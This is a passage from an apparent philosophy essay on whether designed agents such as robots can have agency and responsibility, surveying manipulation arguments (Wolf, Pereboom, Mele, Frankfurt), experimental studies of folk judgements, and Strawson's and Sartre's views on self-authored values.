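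Jaeger therefore disagrees with Berkich, although both deny agency to present-day machines. Berkich claims in line 2 of his argument that nothing with a designer and programmer can have original agency. On Jaeger's account, if scientists designed a cell from scratch and it began to make its own parts, its goal of staying alive would be as much its own as a wild bacterium's. For him, agency depends on how a thing works once it exists. Berkich could insist that such a cell isn't a machine, or that nobody programmed it, but he denied R2D3 agency because Ted had designed the robot, and people would have designed the cell too.

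Popa considers almost the same case and reaches the opposite conclusion. Scientists might design synthetic organisms that reproduce because this is cheaper than manufacturing each generation. She holds that the goals of the research programme would then explain both the offspring and their behaviour, whereas survival and reproduction count as an animal's own goals. Her explanation works while the research continues. But a laboratory might design a microbe to clean up oil and then lose the project's funding, while some of the microbes survive in a drain. Years later, they might still be taking in nutrients and repairing their membranes. The research programme would explain why microbes of this type are in the drain but not what they are doing now, and nobody would be left whose decision they could be carrying out.

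## Designed and manipulated agents

Putnam's replies left open whether an agent still decides for itself if a designer planned that very decision in advance. Testing this requires a case of a system with every human capacity and also a designer. Philosophers of free will have invented such cases since at least 1981, usually with people instead of machines.

### Wolf's android

Wolf (1981), in *The Importance of Free Will*, imagines an android that nobody could tell from a human being. A programmer determines its actions, choices and thoughts, and stays connected to it so he can program its responses moment to moment. Nothing it does surprises him. Wolf likens the pair to an author and a character, or to a magician and a person whose thoughts and movements the magician completely controls.

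Wolf asks how it would make sense to feel about the android. We have "reactive attitudes" towards people, such as gratitude and resentment. A car that won't start may annoy us, but punishing it would be absurd, so we take a mechanic's objective attitude towards it. Wolf thinks only the objective attitude fits the facts about the android, since it has no ultimate control over its values, personality or actions. She allows that it might choose what it does, but only as its programmer had programmed it to choose.

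As Berkich objected, a programmer like this is an operator, and resenting the android means resenting the programmer. Berkich added a variation in which the operator is a brain in a vat that can see and act only through the android. Because the android has in effect become the brain's body, locking up the brain while the android went free would be as pointless as locking up an ordinary operator's android and letting the operator go.

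So the operated android involves only one agent, and it cannot show that programming takes autonomy away from a second. Wolf's magician is harder to dismiss, because the person under the spell has his own mind and we can ask what remains of his agency. Separately, if "ultimate control" means having chosen all of one's values, including those that guided each choice, Galen Strawson's regress argument implies that nobody has it, programmed or not.

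### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom also imagines controllers, but places them further from the decision in each successive case. He argues against compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and responsibly even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Matheson (2016) explains that the manipulated agent in a manipulation argument like Pereboom's is supposed to be a counterexample to compatibilist conditions for responsibility.

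In each of Pereboom's cases Professor Plum decides, for selfish reasons, to murder Ms White. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four compatibilist conditions that Plum meets every time. His decision flows from his character without constraint. He wants to act on the desires that move him. His reasoning is at least moderately responsive to reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. The cases differ only in what makes him reason selfishly:

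| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly |
|---|---|
| Button | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which strengthens his selfish reasoning enough to ensure the murder |
| Programmed | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time |
| Trained | His home and community trained him rigorously to reason that way |
| Ordinary | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world |

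Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases gives a principled reason to hold Plum responsible in one but not the other. It seems arbitrary, for instance, to excuse him if the programming happened a few seconds before the decision but blame him if it happened forty years earlier. Pereboom also doesn't think the scientists' intentions matter, since a machine that came into existence by chance could do the same thing to Plum, and he would be no more responsible. He concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. In his view, Plum lacks responsibility in all four cases because factors beyond his control determine his decision.

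Pereboom's argument does not support a difference in kind between the robot and the worker. The programmed Plum is the nearest counterpart to a robot with human capacities. If determinism is true, the worker is in the position of the trained or the ordinary Plum, and the argument would excuse her as well. To keep a difference in kind, we would have to agree with Pereboom that the programmed Plum is not responsible but reject his extension of that verdict to the trained Plum.

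### Mele's zygote

The programmed Plum is a slightly unfair example of a designed agent, because his programmers biased his reasoning towards selfishness. Alfred Mele, another philosopher of free will, describes a designed agent without this bias. Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows both its laws and its complete state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has ideal self-control, and nobody interferes with him. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain action is best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

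In this version Diana plans only one event. Gudmunsen (2023) points out in *Artificial Moral Agency* that her design might then excuse Ernie for that one action but not for anything else he does. Mele's modified version, in which Diana plans everything Ernie does, is a closer parallel to a designed machine.

Mele uses the case to challenge compatibilists, but he also says they should reply that there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any other zygote does in a deterministic universe. If that reply is right, even complete design does not remove autonomy. If it is wrong, Ernie may lack autonomy because of Diana's detailed plan, not merely because she made him. No engineer could deduce what a robot with human capacities would do thirty years later, so it would not follow that the robot lacks autonomy too.

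### Ann, Beth and the history of a value

Mele uses another pair of characters to show the difference between structural and history-sensitive accounts of autonomy. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of reflection. The dean wants Beth to be like Ann but fails to persuade her, so he has psychologists find out what motivates Ann and has brainwashers give Beth the same hierarchy of values, erasing whatever competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and on reflection approves of her new life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

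On a structural account, Ann and Beth are equally autonomous, because their attitudes fit together in the same way and respond to the same reasons. Mele finds it hard to see Beth as anything but the victim of a violation. Since the two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, he attributes the difference between them to how each acquired her values. A history-sensitive account keeps the structural conditions, which Ann also has to meet, and adds one about the past.

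Mele states his version in terms of "pro-attitudes", meaning values, desires, preferences and anything else that inclines someone towards an option. He holds that an agent possesses a pro-attitude authentically over some period only if it is not "compelled*" during that period. A pro-attitude is compelled if she is psychologically unable to do anything voluntarily that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. It is compelled* if, in addition, she did not arrange the compulsion herself. A smoker who paid a hypnotist for an unshakeable disgust at cigarettes would have a compelled attitude but not a compelled* one. Assuming Beth can't shake off her new values, she fails the condition.

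The dean overrode values that Beth already had, but Mele does not limit compulsion to such cases. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain unsheddable values from the start. No agent existed before, so the devil has not bypassed the agent's control over its own mind, yet Mele still thinks it reasonable to call these values compelled. This example makes his theory seem to apply to robots.

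### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered histories

Hakli and Mäkelä came to the question from work on groups. When people found an organisation, their shared purpose becomes the core of its values and the standpoint from which it reviews its own decisions. So the organisation depends on its members even if none of them agrees with its decisions. This argument doesn't fully carry over to robots, because an organisation can act only through its members, whereas a robot eventually acts without its makers. Mele's condition is meant to supply what the argument lacks for robots.

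1. A robot needs at least one built-in pro-attitude, such as a reward function, which scores what a learning system does so that it comes to do more of what scores well. Without one the robot would do nothing, and would not even learn.
2. The robot cannot shed this pro-attitude.
3. Other people put it there, and the robot did not arrange for them to do so.
4. So the pro-attitude is compelled*, and the robot does not possess it authentically.
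5. The same pro-attitude guides whatever the robot goes on to learn.
6. So the robot is not autonomous, and its history undermines its responsibility for actions rooted in that pro-attitude.

This conclusion is meant to hold whatever other capacities the robot has. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* and extend it to partial responsibility. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either, contrary to what some philosophers have suggested, which is that a robot might carry part of the responsibility for what it does in a team with people.

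Step 2 is about what the robot can do now, even though the argument looks purely historical. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt those that reasons best support. A robot with that ability might be able to drop the values its engineers gave it, which would make step 2 false. If it can't, it lacks an ability that they assume people have, and its history is not the only problem. They illustrate this ability with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends as a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot that got bored with its factory and took up mathematics. But the mercenary's values came from his father, just as a robot's come from its engineers, and he is impressive because he later gave those values up.

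Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that a robot always revises its values according to its original reward function, which it can't revise. The mercenary may be no different. Presumably he gave up killing because other people's suffering bothered him, which he neither chose nor could help. Hakli and Mäkelä accept, following Mele, that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent, so it could be evolution as well as an engineer. In that case step 4 applies to the mercenary too. He can shed many of his other attitudes, but so can the robot they describe.

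Gudmunsen makes a related complaint about their 2019 paper, where they again answer the objection about genes and upbringing by saying that only the *kind* of determination matters. The complaint is that the objector need not be worried about determinism. She wants to know which condition an ordinary person meets and the designed agent does not.

Mele's theory doesn't clearly supply a difference in kind either. Diana designed Ernie down to the last atom, and Mele thinks compatibilists should call him free and responsible. The devil's creature is in a worse position, mostly because it cannot shed the values the devil gave it. A robot could have a designer without having fixed values.

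### The hard line

Michael McKenna sorts replies to manipulation arguments into two groups. Those who give a hard-line reply say that the manipulated agent is free and responsible after all. Those who give a soft-line reply say that he is not, but that he differs from ordinary people in some relevant way.

Harry Frankfurt takes the hard line. On his theory, which builds on a hierarchy of desires, a person who identifies with what moves her to act is responsible for the action, however she came to identify with it. He argues that circumstances we don't control form all of us, and may change us radically without making us less responsible. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Frankfurt concludes that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". He sees no paradox in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. Gary Watson agrees and suggests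 looking at what a given design has produced. If a designed agent isn't responsible, we should be able to name some present capacity that its designer failed to give it.

This is convincing about Ernie but much less so about Beth on the morning after the brainwashing, when Frankfurt would have to say that she is as responsible as Ann for cancelling lunch with an old friend to work. McKenna himself has called this sort of verdict jarring. A structural theorist might reply that Beth's memories, friendships and half-finished plans would clash with her new values, so the parts of her mind would not yet fit together. That may explain some of our unease. But we can suppose that the brainwashers were thorough enough to deal with the friendships too, and this seems to make matters worse for Beth. Experiments on lay judgements of manipulation can test whether people outside philosophy share the intuition.

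McKenna's own reply, *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), is more cautious. *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011) describes it as a six-case argument, modelled on Pereboom's and intended to establish a stalemate. If no relevant difference separates neighbouring cases, the series can also be read in reverse. Someone who starts with the ordinary Plum, and thinks that a normal adult acting on his own reasons may well be responsible, can apply that thought to the trained and programmed Plums and then to the one with the button.

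A stalemate is enough for a compatibilist, who only has to show that Pereboom hasn't refuted her. But it doesn't support a difference in kind, because the programmed Plum and the ordinary Plum are still either both responsible or both not responsible.

### Looking for a relevant difference

Soft-line replies look more promising for that defender, since they aim to separate manipulated agents from the rest of us, but how much they help depends on where they draw the line. John Martin Fischer, whose theory of responsibility includes a condition about history, excuses the Plum who is manipulated with a button, because the process that led to the murder was not Plum's own. He does not excuse the programmed Plum, whose way of reasoning came from the scientists but may still be his own. Mele recommends a similar division between manipulators, who override beliefs and values that somebody already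 has, and designers, who create an agent with no earlier beliefs or values to override.

This also answers Pereboom's point about timing. He is right that the number of years between the programming and the murder is irrelevant, but it matters whether the programming displaced the values of someone who already existed. Fischer draws the line between the button and the programming, so a robot with human capacities would be on the same side as the worker.

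A defender of the difference in kind therefore has to draw the line one step later, between the programmed Plum and the trained one. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a way to do this in 2017, with a theory of which of an action's causes counts as its source. Roughly, the source is the cause with which the action varies most reliably across different circumstances. Whether I go home generally depends on whether I decide to, so my decision is normally the source of my going. It would not be the source if a kidnapper were determined to take me home whatever I decided. Ernie's action depends on his deliberation, but Diana shaped that deliberation to suit her plan and would have built a different zygote if she had wanted a different event. Deery and Nahmias therefore trace the action to her.

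Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a source outside the agent doesn't always excuse him. If a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, the pothole might count as the source of the crash by this test, but the driver is plainly to blame. Gudmunsen responds by counting only other agents as sources that undermine autonomy. On his condition, a person is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of her doing it, even if that agent didn't intend the result. If Diana knew that implanting the zygote would also cause Mary to do something twenty years later, Diana would be manipulating Mary even if she cared only about Ernie.

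Ordinary people mostly pass this test. Parents choose to have a child, but that doesn't make them the source of the child's actions, because the child's genes depend on chance and evolution. Through our upbringing, other people may be the source of some of our habits, but not of most of what we do. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might fail the test more generally. Gudmunsen can therefore point to a difference between people and designed agents, which Hakli and Mäkelä could not.

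Suppose instead that Beth had walked through a freak electrical field that altered her brain exactly as the brainwashers did. No agent is the source of her new industriousness, so on Gudmunsen's condition her history leaves her autonomy intact. He accepts this, comparing the field to the luck of being born in one country rather than another. But this Beth has lost the values she spent years refining and gained the same new ones as the Beth whom the dean had brainwashed. Only the dean wronged her, but it is much harder to believe that her new values are her own if they came from the field and not if they came from the dean. Fischer and Mele's explanation, that something overrode what she already valued, applies equally to both Beths.

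The philosopher Bartek Chomanski discusses artificial persons whose makers program them to find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. These servants might be able to reflect on their desires and still find it almost impossible to choose another career. Chomanski calls such programming manipulative. It is a disturbing way to treat somebody because the makers leave the servants only one life they could want. Cases like this tempt people to blame design itself, but makers who gave their creations varied inclinations and the power to revise them would have designed them just as deliberately without closing off their options in this way.

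### Can anyone design a responsible agent?

In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen argues that designers are the source of most of what present-day artificial systems do, including those produced by ordinary machine learning. He reasons that if designers had wanted a system to do something else, they would have built it differently. They would also have allowed for a change in its surroundings, as someone designing a golf ball for the Moon might choose a heavier material. Giving a machine the function of deciding for itself would not change this, because its designer would still have to choose its eyes and its brain. He thinks the best hope is to let artificial agents evolve, so that much of their character comes from a process that no agent directs in detail.

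The point about eyes and brains uses the idea of a source too broadly. Someone who builds a robot without wings is the reason it never flies, but that doesn't make her the source of its decision to turn left. To apply Deery and Nahmias's test, we would ask whether the turn varies more reliably with her choices or with the robot's own reasoning about what is in front of it. The answer may well be her choices if the robot is a simple machine that she built to turn left, but it would more likely be the robot's own reasoning if it has human capacities and left the laboratory years ago.

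In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories constrain the designer much more severely than others. The constraints could vary as follows. On Frankfurt's theory, an engineer would have to give the system the right structure of attitudes, and its past would be irrelevant. On Fischer's, the system's way of reasoning would also have to be its own, which it could be from the start. On a theory that rules out other agents as sources, the engineer would have to leave much to chance, evolution or the system itself.

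This claim is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that any existing machine is responsible. But the argument from authorship was also about what is possible, since it concluded that no increase in a shared capacity could close the gap between robot and worker. If even one designed system could be responsible, having a designer would not be what prevents the crate robot from being responsible.

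### Acting without being responsible

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right that an engineered history removes responsibility from a robot with every human capacity, it would not follow that the robot isn't an agent. Pereboom describes Plum as making a genuine decision because otherwise the murder could not be a counterexample to theories of free decision. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves say that robots can plan, decide and pursue goals. Similarly, if brainwashing excuses Beth for neglecting her friends, she is still the one who neglects them and writes the extra papers.

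Buckareff is an exception, because he argues that the button destroys Plum's agency along with his freedom. He offers this as a soft-line reply to Pereboom, similar in strategy to the one in Demetriou's *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (2010). His argument starts from cases in which an intention or desire causes the right movement in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. He wanted to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. In a related example from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist detects what a person intends to do and decides to produce the nerve impulses that carry it out. The person moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether he moves at all.

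Buckareff finds the same pattern in the button case. Plum sets out to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists take over and steer the process to the result they want. On Buckareff's account, an exercise of agency must begin with the agent's own intention and remain under the agent's guidance until it is complete. Plum begins the process but does not guide it. An implant that carried out the scientists' intentions would undermine his agency just as they do, even if no other people were present.

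Buckareff contrasts the scientists' interference with a prosthesis that replaces damaged tissue in Plum's brain and restores his ability to make up his own mind. Engineers designed the prosthesis too, but it is part of the system that makes his decisions. The program of a robot with human capacities resembles the prosthesis more than the scientists' implant. Without the program, the robot couldn't make decisions at all, so the program doesn't take over a decision the robot was already making. Buckareff restricts his argument to direct manipulation, so it would apply to the person under Wolf's magician but not to a machine whose programmers have finished their work.

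## Experiments on how people judge programmed agents

Most people who hear about the robot and the worker probably feel that the robot's decision belongs to its programmer. The reason may be that the programmer wrote the rule, as the argument from authorship requires, but it may instead be that the programmer wanted exactly this result, or that people believe robots feel nothing. Psychologists and experimental philosophers can separate these possibilities by giving people slightly different versions of a story and comparing their judgements.

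### Blame when somebody planned the act

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), asked whether people blame someone less for a crime if somebody else intended it. In their story, a government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, leaving a city without food. A group of workers hears on the government news channel that a nearby village has plenty, so they raid it and kill innocent people. In one version, the government planned all of this to start a war. In the other, it caused the destruction by mistake. The workers face the same shortage in both versions, and nothing suggests that they know of any plan.

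Seventy-eight people in the United States, recruited online, each read one version and rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid.

A second study, with 334 people, makes it unlikely that the workers received less blame simply because the scheming government looked so wicked. This time the government planned a raid in both versions, but the workers attacked either the intended village or another one on the opposite side of the country. Participants blamed the government almost equally in both versions (6.05 and 6.01), but they blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.89) than for attacking the wrong one (4.27). The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but any difference is surprising, since the workers did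 much the same thing for the same reason.

Phillips and Shaw's last study used four different stories and 300 people. Some participants rated whether the planner had *made* the others act, and the average rating was 3.51 when the situation was an accident and 5.27 when it was planned. Others rated whether the situation had caused the act, and the plan made no difference to their ratings, so people did not think a planned food shortage was harder to resist than an accidental one. They seem to have seen the workers as controlled by the government, and this impression statistically accounted for part of the drop in blame. But Phillips and Shaw measured the impression of control without varying it separately, so they cannot be certain it came before the judgement about blame.

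These results suggest why premise 4, that the robot executes its programmer's decision, is appealing. People might readily attribute the crate robot's handling of a leaking crate to its programmer, who intended it, but less readily attribute its handling of a hissing crate to the programmer. The studies don't test this prediction, however, because the workers were humans with their own values, and the government changed only their circumstances.

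### Which part of manipulation matters

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated manipulation into its parts. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 online participants, using six stories in which one person or thing affects a second, who then brings about a third party's death. In one story, a tourist drops a pill from a skyscraper into the coffee of a businessman sitting opposite Cedric at breakfast. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up and deliberately knocks the table into Cedric, who hits his head and dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman does the same because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

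Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the businessman was morally responsible, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings into one responsibility score. Across all six stories, the average score for a person in the businessman's position was 5.74 when the first cause was an accident and 3.52 when it was a mind-controlling plot. The average rating for free will fell from 5.62 to 2.64.

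A pigeon and a murderous tourist differ in many ways, so the other six experiments added one feature at a time:

| Feature added to the first cause | Second person's responsibility score |
|---|---|
| Being human | No reliable change |
| Acting on purpose | No reliable change |
| Foreseeing what the second person will do | No reliable change |
| Intending the second person's action | Fell from 4.93 to 4.53 |
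| Intending the death as well | Fell from 5.44 to 4.87, if the second person also intended it |
| Bypassing the second person's reasoning | Fell from 5.42 to 3.63, if the second person also intended the death |

Bypassing someone's reasoning means making them act without going through their normal ways of deliberating and forming desires. In the last comparison, the tourist wants Cedric dead in both versions. In one, he splashes the businessman with hot coffee, knowing how the businessman will react. In the other, he drugs him. Among characters who meant to kill, only those whose reasoning had been bypassed scored below the midpoint of the scale on average.

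Murray and Lombrozo explain the effect of intentions by how reliably an outcome depends on each person. Someone who intends an outcome will usually find another way to it if the first way fails, so the outcome depends less on anyone else involved. This is close to Deery and Nahmias's test for the source of an action. But in three of the experiments, participants also gave the first cause a lower score when the second intended the death, although the second could not have influenced the first. Some of the apparent effect of control may therefore come from two people sharing a plan or an outcome. The two experiments that involved bypassing were the only ones in which the manipulator affected the other person's score significantly more than the other person affected the manipulator's.

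Murray and Lombrozo use this result against arguments like Pereboom's. If manipulation seems to excuse people because it bypasses their reasoning, then ordinary deterministic causes differ in a relevant way, because they can work *through* a person's reasoning. This also weakens the analogy between programming and manipulation, because a robot's first program, like the prosthesis in Buckareff's example, does not bypass any reasoning.

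The experiments do not test that last step, because the person with the coffee always had desires before anyone interfered. The drug and nut stories also differ in more than bypassing. A scalded man has his own reason to jump up, even if he responds to it badly, while the drug gives the businessman a desire to kill that he had no reason to have.

A 2013 study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise, comes closer to the case of a designed agent. Feltz gave people Pereboom's four cases and found that their ratings of the agent's freedom and responsibility differed across all four. But the average fell below the midpoint only when someone manipulated the agent directly, not when the manipulators had programmed him genetically. Someone who appeals to common sense to defend a difference in kind would have hoped that people would excuse the programmed agent more clearly.

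Feltz also found that a brain tumour excused the agent significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. That gives some support to Gudmunsen, who treats Beth's brainwashing by the dean differently from the same change caused by a freak electrical field.

*Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (Taylor and Maranges, 2020) reports three experiments in which a substantial number of participants did not hold agents responsible if those agents had been manipulated in the past. Taylor and Maranges conclude, against earlier research, that people ordinarily judge responsibility partly by an agent's history. This suggests that Mele describes common sense better than Frankfurt does, but having been manipulated in the past differs from having a designer.

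### Humans, cyborgs and robots

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle asked 197 online volunteers to each judge one of five characters: a normal human, a human unable to use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot (Brown University, 2014). Each volunteer rated how much blame the character deserved for seven wrongs of varying seriousness, then answered questions about what the character was capable of and whether it had a soul.

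Volunteers blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the robot and the human without self-control least. They mostly thought the cyborg had no soul, yet firmly credited it with free will. The best predictors of how much free will and blame they attributed to an agent were its capacity to choose intentionally and its freedom from other people's control.

A second experiment with 124 new volunteers used four characters, one for each combination of having or lacking a soul and being able or unable to choose. Although 68 per cent of the volunteers believed in souls, whether a character had a soul explained only 7 per cent of the judgements about free will and none of those about blame.

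So a mechanical body did not count against the cyborg. Malle infers that people could come to see a robot as free if they believed it could make independent, intentional choices. That is plausible, but the design does not establish it, because the cyborg had a human brain and the robot in the second experiment was designed to have neither a soul nor the ability to choose. No participants judged a robot that the story explicitly described as able to choose.

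Freedom from other people's control is the predictor closest to the argument from authorship. It could mean that nobody is controlling the agent now, or that nobody determined in advance what it would do. The crate robot working in an empty warehouse is free from control only in the first sense. Volunteers who rated "control" might have had either sense in mind.

### Robots that learn and robots that feel

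In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall varied how robots came to behave as they do. They built on an experiment by Joshua Shepherd, who described humanoid robots living among people. One robot, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Shepherd's participants tended to consider Sal free and responsible if they had read that the robots were conscious, and tended not to if they had read that the robots were not conscious.

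In the first study by Nahmias and his colleagues, 324 undergraduates at Georgia State University read about future humanoid robots or, in a control group, about ordinary people. The robots could be told apart from humans only by looking inside them. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, for instance by picking up languages in conversation, while others read that the robots came preprogrammed with everything they needed. All the students then read about everyday conduct, such as yelling after a car door closes on a hand or hesitating between two cereals. They rated statements about free will, responsibility, emotion and reasoning from 1 to 7.

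The students rated the robots lower than the humans on every capacity, although the two behaved identically. Whether the robots had learned or were preprogrammed had no detectable effect on any measure. A second study, with a final sample of 278 students, also compared learned and preprogrammed robots and found no effect. Nahmias and colleagues do not print the figures for either comparison.

They suggest that learning may matter less to people than other facts about robots, or that a few sentences cannot change the common view that robots are fully preprogrammed. Another reason not to treat the result as evidence against authorship is that the stories varied where the robots' knowledge came from, but not who had chosen their goals. A robot can learn Portuguese from its neighbours and still use it for whatever its makers intended. A closer test would compare two crate robots with equal understanding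 and feeling, one whose programmer wrote the leak clause and one that added the clause based on its own damage records.

Whether robots could feel affected students' judgments more than whether they could learn. In the second study, some students read that the robots really felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, while others read that they only appeared to. Students attributed somewhat more free will to the robots described as conscious, though the result was at the conventional threshold for significance (p = .05). They did not hold these robots more responsible or think them better at reasoning. The emotions students attributed to the robots, including basic ones such as fear and sadness and social ones such as guilt, pride and regret, statistically helped explain the difference in attributed free will.

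Nahmias and colleagues propose that an agent is free only if things can matter to it. They argue that things can matter to an agent only if it can suffer or be disappointed when a choice turns out badly and enjoy it when a choice goes well. This fits the warehouse example, where the worker adopted her exception because a colleague's injury mattered to her. The proposal also resembles Jaeger's contrast between algorithms and living things, though he does not use the capacity to feel to distinguish them.

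The evidence for the proposal is limited. The story about conscious robots explicitly described them as having emotions, so it is unsurprising that students who read it attributed more emotion to them. To test whether emotion in particular matters, researchers would have to describe robots that see colours and feel warmth but never care about anything, and compare them with robots that do care.

Monroe's team emphasises choice and Nahmias's team emphasises feeling, but their results may be compatible. Participants would naturally assume that a cyborg with a human brain can both feel and choose, so its high rating for free will could reflect either capacity. Neither team's explanation depends much on whether an agent wrote its own rules.

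### From the source of an intuition to its truth

Philosophers disagree about what findings like these can prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, some hold that no conclusion about what we ought to do follows from the psychology of moral judgement, while others think psychology can show that moral judgements are unreliable. These positions are compatible. If people excused a robot only when it was painted red, we would stop trusting their verdicts about robots, but we still wouldn't know which robots to excuse.

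The workers who raided the village are a harder example. Pereboom thinks a manipulator's intentions are irrelevant to whether the manipulated person is responsible. If he is right, the participants who blamed the workers less because the government had planned the raid were making a mistake, and Phillips and Shaw have found what causes it. Deery and Nahmias could reply that the plan matters because it may make the government the source of the raid. The ratings are consistent with both views, so a larger sample would not help to choose between them.

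Opinion about machines may also be changing. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism’s Revenge*, observes that users increasingly attribute mental states to AI systems, sometimes playfully and sometimes in earnest. Nahmias's students had to imagine robots that could hold a conversation, and people who now talk to AI systems every day might answer differently. But if the crate robot's rating for free will rose over ten years while its program stayed the same, the people judging it would have changed, and the robot would be no more of an agent than before.

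## Whether anyone writes all of their own criteria

The worker seems to be the author of her exception if the story starts on the day of the accident. A leaking crate burned her colleague, nobody told her what to do about it, and she made up the rule herself. Premise 2 of the argument from authorship contains only this account.

But another worker might have seen the same accident and only bought thicker gloves. This one drew a different conclusion because she cares about the people she works with. Suppose she cares about them partly because other people's pain has always upset her, and partly because her parents made her apologise whenever she hurt her brother. She chose neither her temperament nor her parents. So her exception, like the robot's, can be traced back to things that somebody or something else supplied.

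She may have helped make herself kind. Perhaps she was a selfish teenager who disliked being selfish and tried to change. She would then have written one more of her own criteria, but we could still ask why she disliked selfishness.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) presents what he calls the Basic Argument. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

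1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they value.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in certain respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. Nobody can make a reasoned choice about how to be without already having some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals.
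5. To be truly responsible for the result, they must be truly responsible for those principles too, and so must have chosen them.
6. That choice required still earlier principles, which they must also have chosen, and so on.
7. So true responsibility requires people to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that someone could justly go to heaven or hell for ever. Compatibilists reject step 2 because they think ordinary responsibility requires much less. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that Strawson's argument is unpersuasive because common sense partly supports and partly contradicts its demand for self-creation.

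Whether the worker wrote her own criteria doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved, because the regress also works if we leave responsibility out. Suppose somebody has chosen every one of her criteria. She chose the first, C₁, in the light of another, C₂, which she chose in the light of C₃, and so on. The series can't be circular, since each criterion must be in place before the choice it guides, and it can't end with a criterion she didn't choose, since we supposed she chose them all. So either it has no end, or it ends with a choice that no criterion guided.

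An endless series of choices is impossible for anyone who has lived for a finite time and made a finite number of choices, and it might not help much anyway. Klemick points out in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation* that every choice in such a series would still follow from earlier criteria, so it would remain unclear whether the agent controlled her will or was controlled by it.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but says that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on how they already are. If the worker reformed herself as a teenager, there was a first time she tried, and heredity, experience or chance must explain why she tried then and in that way. Chance would not make her the author of her criteria any more than a random number would make the robot the author of its own.

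### Sartre's student

That leaves a first choice that no criterion guides. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, comes close to saying that human beings do choose like this. He contrasts them with a paper-knife, whose maker knows what it is for before making it. Sartre, an atheist, thinks that nobody had a purpose in mind for human beings, so they exist first and make themselves into something afterwards. The crate robot is like the paper-knife, because its purpose existed before it did.

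His example is one of his own students, who wanted to go to England and join the Free French Forces to avenge his elder brother, killed by the Germans in 1940. But his parents were quarrelling, his father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived alone with him and had no other consolation. He would certainly help her if he stayed, while leaving would serve a whole nation but might end with him stuck in a camp in Spain or filling in forms in an office.

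Sartre argues that nothing could make this decision for the student. Christian doctrine required him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but didn't settle whether his neighbour was his mother or his fellow fighters, or which road was harder. Kant's principle of treating people as ends and never merely as means didn't settle the choice either, because whichever he chose, he risked using the others as means. The student proposed to follow his strongest feeling. Sartre objects that he could only measure his love for his mother by what he did for her, so he would have to stay to find out whether he loved her enough to stay. Even asking for advice was a way of choosing, since the student would know when he picked a priest that one who supported the resistance would give different advice from one who collaborated. Sartre's own advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say,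 invent."

If Sartre is right, the student decides what will count as a good reason for him, which is much more than writing an exception to somebody else's rule. Critics complained that this made moral choice a matter of whim. Sartre answered that one can do without a whim, but the student has to choose, because doing nothing would also be a choice. He compared the student to a painter, whom nobody considers irresponsible for having no rule in advance about which picture to paint.

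### Taylor's objection to radical choice

The philosopher Charles Taylor objected in 1976 that a radical choice of this kind only dresses up "what is really a de facto preference" as a moral choice (quoted in Klemick). If nothing had any worth for the student before he chose, he could not have judged that staying was better, and would simply have found himself staying.

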